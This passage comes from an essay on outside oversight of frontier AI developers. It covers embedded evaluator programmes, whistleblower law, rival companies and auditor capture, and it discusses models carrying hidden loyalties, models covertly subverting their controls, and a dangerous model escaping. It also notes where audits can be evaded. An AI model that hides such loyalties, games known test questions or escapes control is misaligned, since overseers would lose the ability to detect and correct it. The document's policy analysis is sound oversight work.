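Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR team much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. This may be the most useful term of the arrangement for detecting capture, because an engineer who has received a strange instruction might mention it over lunch long before making a formal complaint. The exceptions are customer data, details of model architecture and anything covered by lawyer-client privilege. A careful conspirator could try to use the privilege exception to hide messages by copying a lawyer into all of them.

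OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The terms are narrower than Anthropic's, and they differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks, and OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on any request to see more. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public would depend on that committee to act.

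Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for models that try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the team, its members must involve the company before any substantive conversation. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Under such rules, an employee who suspected the leadership would be wise to say nothing to the team.

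OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026; cited earlier as thezvi) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article objects to are in the assessors' own announcements.

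Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. The assessors might find a secret loyalty that an engineer had planted but miss one that the chief executive had ordered, because they would have to learn that the chief executive's intentions differed from the company's official ones. They would have a better chance if their task included comparing the training data with the published spec.

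There are also very few evaluators. Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He says large banks get bigger teams of examiners who rotate. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, three researchers had six days on site. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

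Random sampling can make up for some of this. Suppose a faction's scheme left traces in 50 of a million transcripts. Evaluators who read 10,000 transcripts chosen at random would have a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^50) of finding at least one trace, if they recognised it. With 50,000 transcripts, the chance would be 92 per cent. But if the company chooses which transcripts to hand over, reading more of them may not help.

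### Employees who talk to outsiders

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said his managers told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job, but gave him no details and nothing in writing (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied punishing anyone for safety concerns and said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group.

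Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The facts fit a company that was silencing its critics, but also one that had caught a few like-minded employees passing confidential material to an outside group that shared their views, as a faction might do. The researchers invited OpenAI to put its specific concerns in writing, and an independent person who could see the evidence might settle the matter. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)).

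SB 53 was supposed to prevent this kind of uncertainty, but it covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, but the law doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

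The report must also concern a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself. An engineer who learned that the model spec had a secret clause favouring the chief executive might struggle to show that this fits either category. Other California law protects employees who report any violation of law to the government, but adding a secret loyalty to a model may not be illegal. A short amendment could make hidden loyalties reportable and add accredited evaluators to the list of people an employee may tell.

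Even generous whistleblower protection would do little to expose the smallest conspiracies. If it made each of ten plotters ten times as likely to talk, their chance of exposure within five years would still be only 0.2 to 11 per cent by David Grimes's formula. Protection matters more when the plotters need help from a hundred colleagues, any of whom might have doubts.

### Rivals with comparable AI

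A competitor can examine a company's products without permission, and it earns money from finding faults. It can question a rival's public model millions of times, hire its former staff and, if its own AI is about as good, recognise tricks that a regulator would miss. But Davidson and colleagues warn that a serious risk remains even when several companies are equally advanced, because executives and officials can still misuse their positions.

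Competition between AI companies can lead them to accept outside checks, but it does little to restrain practices that suit them all. Altman made his promise about embedded evaluators because Amodei had just made one, and critics could then compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's. However, Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

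Davidson and colleagues also propose giving outsiders some of the same capabilities. Companies would disclose their models' capabilities and specs and how they use their computing power, and would give several independent bodies access to the models. Governments would build technical expertise in the executive and the legislature. A legislative committee with its own experts and a strong model could then notice that a company had used a tenth of its chips for an undisclosed training run. A court could test a claim that a model favoured its owner, and would not have to rely on the owner's witnesses to do so.

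The US Congress once had a small body of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment, but defunded it in 1995. Legislators also need access that the company doesn't control. If they use a model through the company's servers, the company may be able to read their questions or cut off their access. It would be safer to have an independent host run the model, or to use models from two competitors.

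However, the abilities an auditor needs are also useful for attacks. A model that can find tampering in a large body of code can probably find flaws in a bank's software, as Anthropic's Mythos could. Each new holder of the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. Much of the benefit doesn't require sharing weights. A legislature's version could keep the safeguards against weapons work, since a legislature doesn't need help with viruses. Hacking abilities are harder to restrict without hindering audits, because defenders and attackers use the same skills.

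More rivals can also speed up the race, leaving less time for the tests that would find a hidden loyalty. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and companies could try to agree on one. But such an agreement works best when the companies trust one another, and a company that is meant to catch its rivals lying shouldn't trust them very much.

A few rivals may be enough to expose a captured leading project. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each rival has a 20 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to do so, and a 2 per cent chance each year of letting a dangerous model escape.

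| Rivals | Chance that none exposes the leader | Chance that at least one lets a model escape in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 8% |

The second rival cuts the chance of failure by 16 percentage points and the fourth by less than one, while each rival adds about two points to the risk of an escape. The best number of rivals depends on which disaster is worse, but with figures close to these it is more than one and fewer than twenty.

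### Who could capture the auditors

The bodies that examine an AI company are vulnerable to a faction for the same reasons the company is. They are small, need rare skills, and recruit from the same circles.

METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leading a safety team at OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the centre. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, now works at Anthropic. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 and is one of only two of its 11 directors who don't also sit on the company's board.

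None of this shows that anyone has softened a finding. The people best able to examine frontier models have usually worked on them, and METR's part in the Hugging Face report was unflattering to OpenAI. But if a faction of safety advocates tried to take over a project, many evaluators would know its members and share some of their beliefs. METR also works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a faction that captured METR would see inside two competitors at once. It couldn't change their models from there, but it could overlook what its friends did, exaggerate what its opponents did, or pass on secrets. An evaluator might also be easier to steal from than a large company. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including a stolen key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

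Money is the more familiar way for an outside evaluator to lose its independence. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and slightly more for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved its false accounts. Donations avoid this conflict, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026.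 But a nonprofit can come to depend on donors with their own doctrine.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but such examiners can be a weak check. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its examiners had missed the danger. He found that many deferred too much to the banks they supervised and were afraid to contradict their own superiors.

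The best evidence on how to keep outside auditors honest comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. It took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In the usual system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and the auditors routinely reported that dirty factories met the legal limit. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Frontier AI developers choose their evaluators much as factories did in the usual system, although a hidden loyalty is far harder to measure than pollution.

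Letting a company choose its auditor weakens the check, because the company needs only one lenient auditor. Suppose six auditors are available, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to overlook a serious problem. If a regulator assigns one at random, the company gets a lenient auditor 10 per cent of the time. If the company can approach all six and choose, it finds a lenient one 47 per cent of the time. SB 813 could create this problem if developers could choose among competing certifiers and gain legal protection from any of them.

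If each auditor misses a problem 10 per cent of the time, two auditors will both miss it only 1 per cent of the time, provided they fail independently. If half of each auditor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, two auditors will both miss the problem about 5.3 per cent of the time, and ten auditors will still all miss it 5 per cent of the time. The auditors should therefore come from different backgrounds and be appointed by different people. A legislature might choose one, a court another and an allied government a third, so that a faction would have to win over all three.

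The same reasoning favours having several regulators. A movement that controlled the White House could weaken federal oversight. It could also challenge state AI laws in court, as Trump ordered the Justice Department to do in December 2025. But it would still have to deal with judges, states such as California and New York, and the European Union. Having several regulators also means that companies face overlapping rules, and that a faction in any one of these places can obstruct those companies.

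Rotation limits how long a captured auditor can do harm. American law requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, and EU law normally requires such companies to change audit firms after ten. Those periods are too long for AI, where a year or two might decide the outcome. But a team that leaves after four months may have only just learned where the records are. It would help to replace a third of the team every six months and to bar auditors from taking a job at the company for some time after they leave.

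Auditors can also publish their methods, so that others can see what they left out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published its own priorities for assessors in September, with four areas to examine and seven principles, including time to fix problems before publication. A list from the company under examination is a weak starting point, and no signatory to the White House accord has to accept anyone else's. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard that a group of evaluators wrote. Publishing the exact test questions in advance would let a faction train its model to pass them. Auditors could instead publish the method at the start and the questions at the end, and keep records so that a second team, appointed by someone else, could repeat the work.
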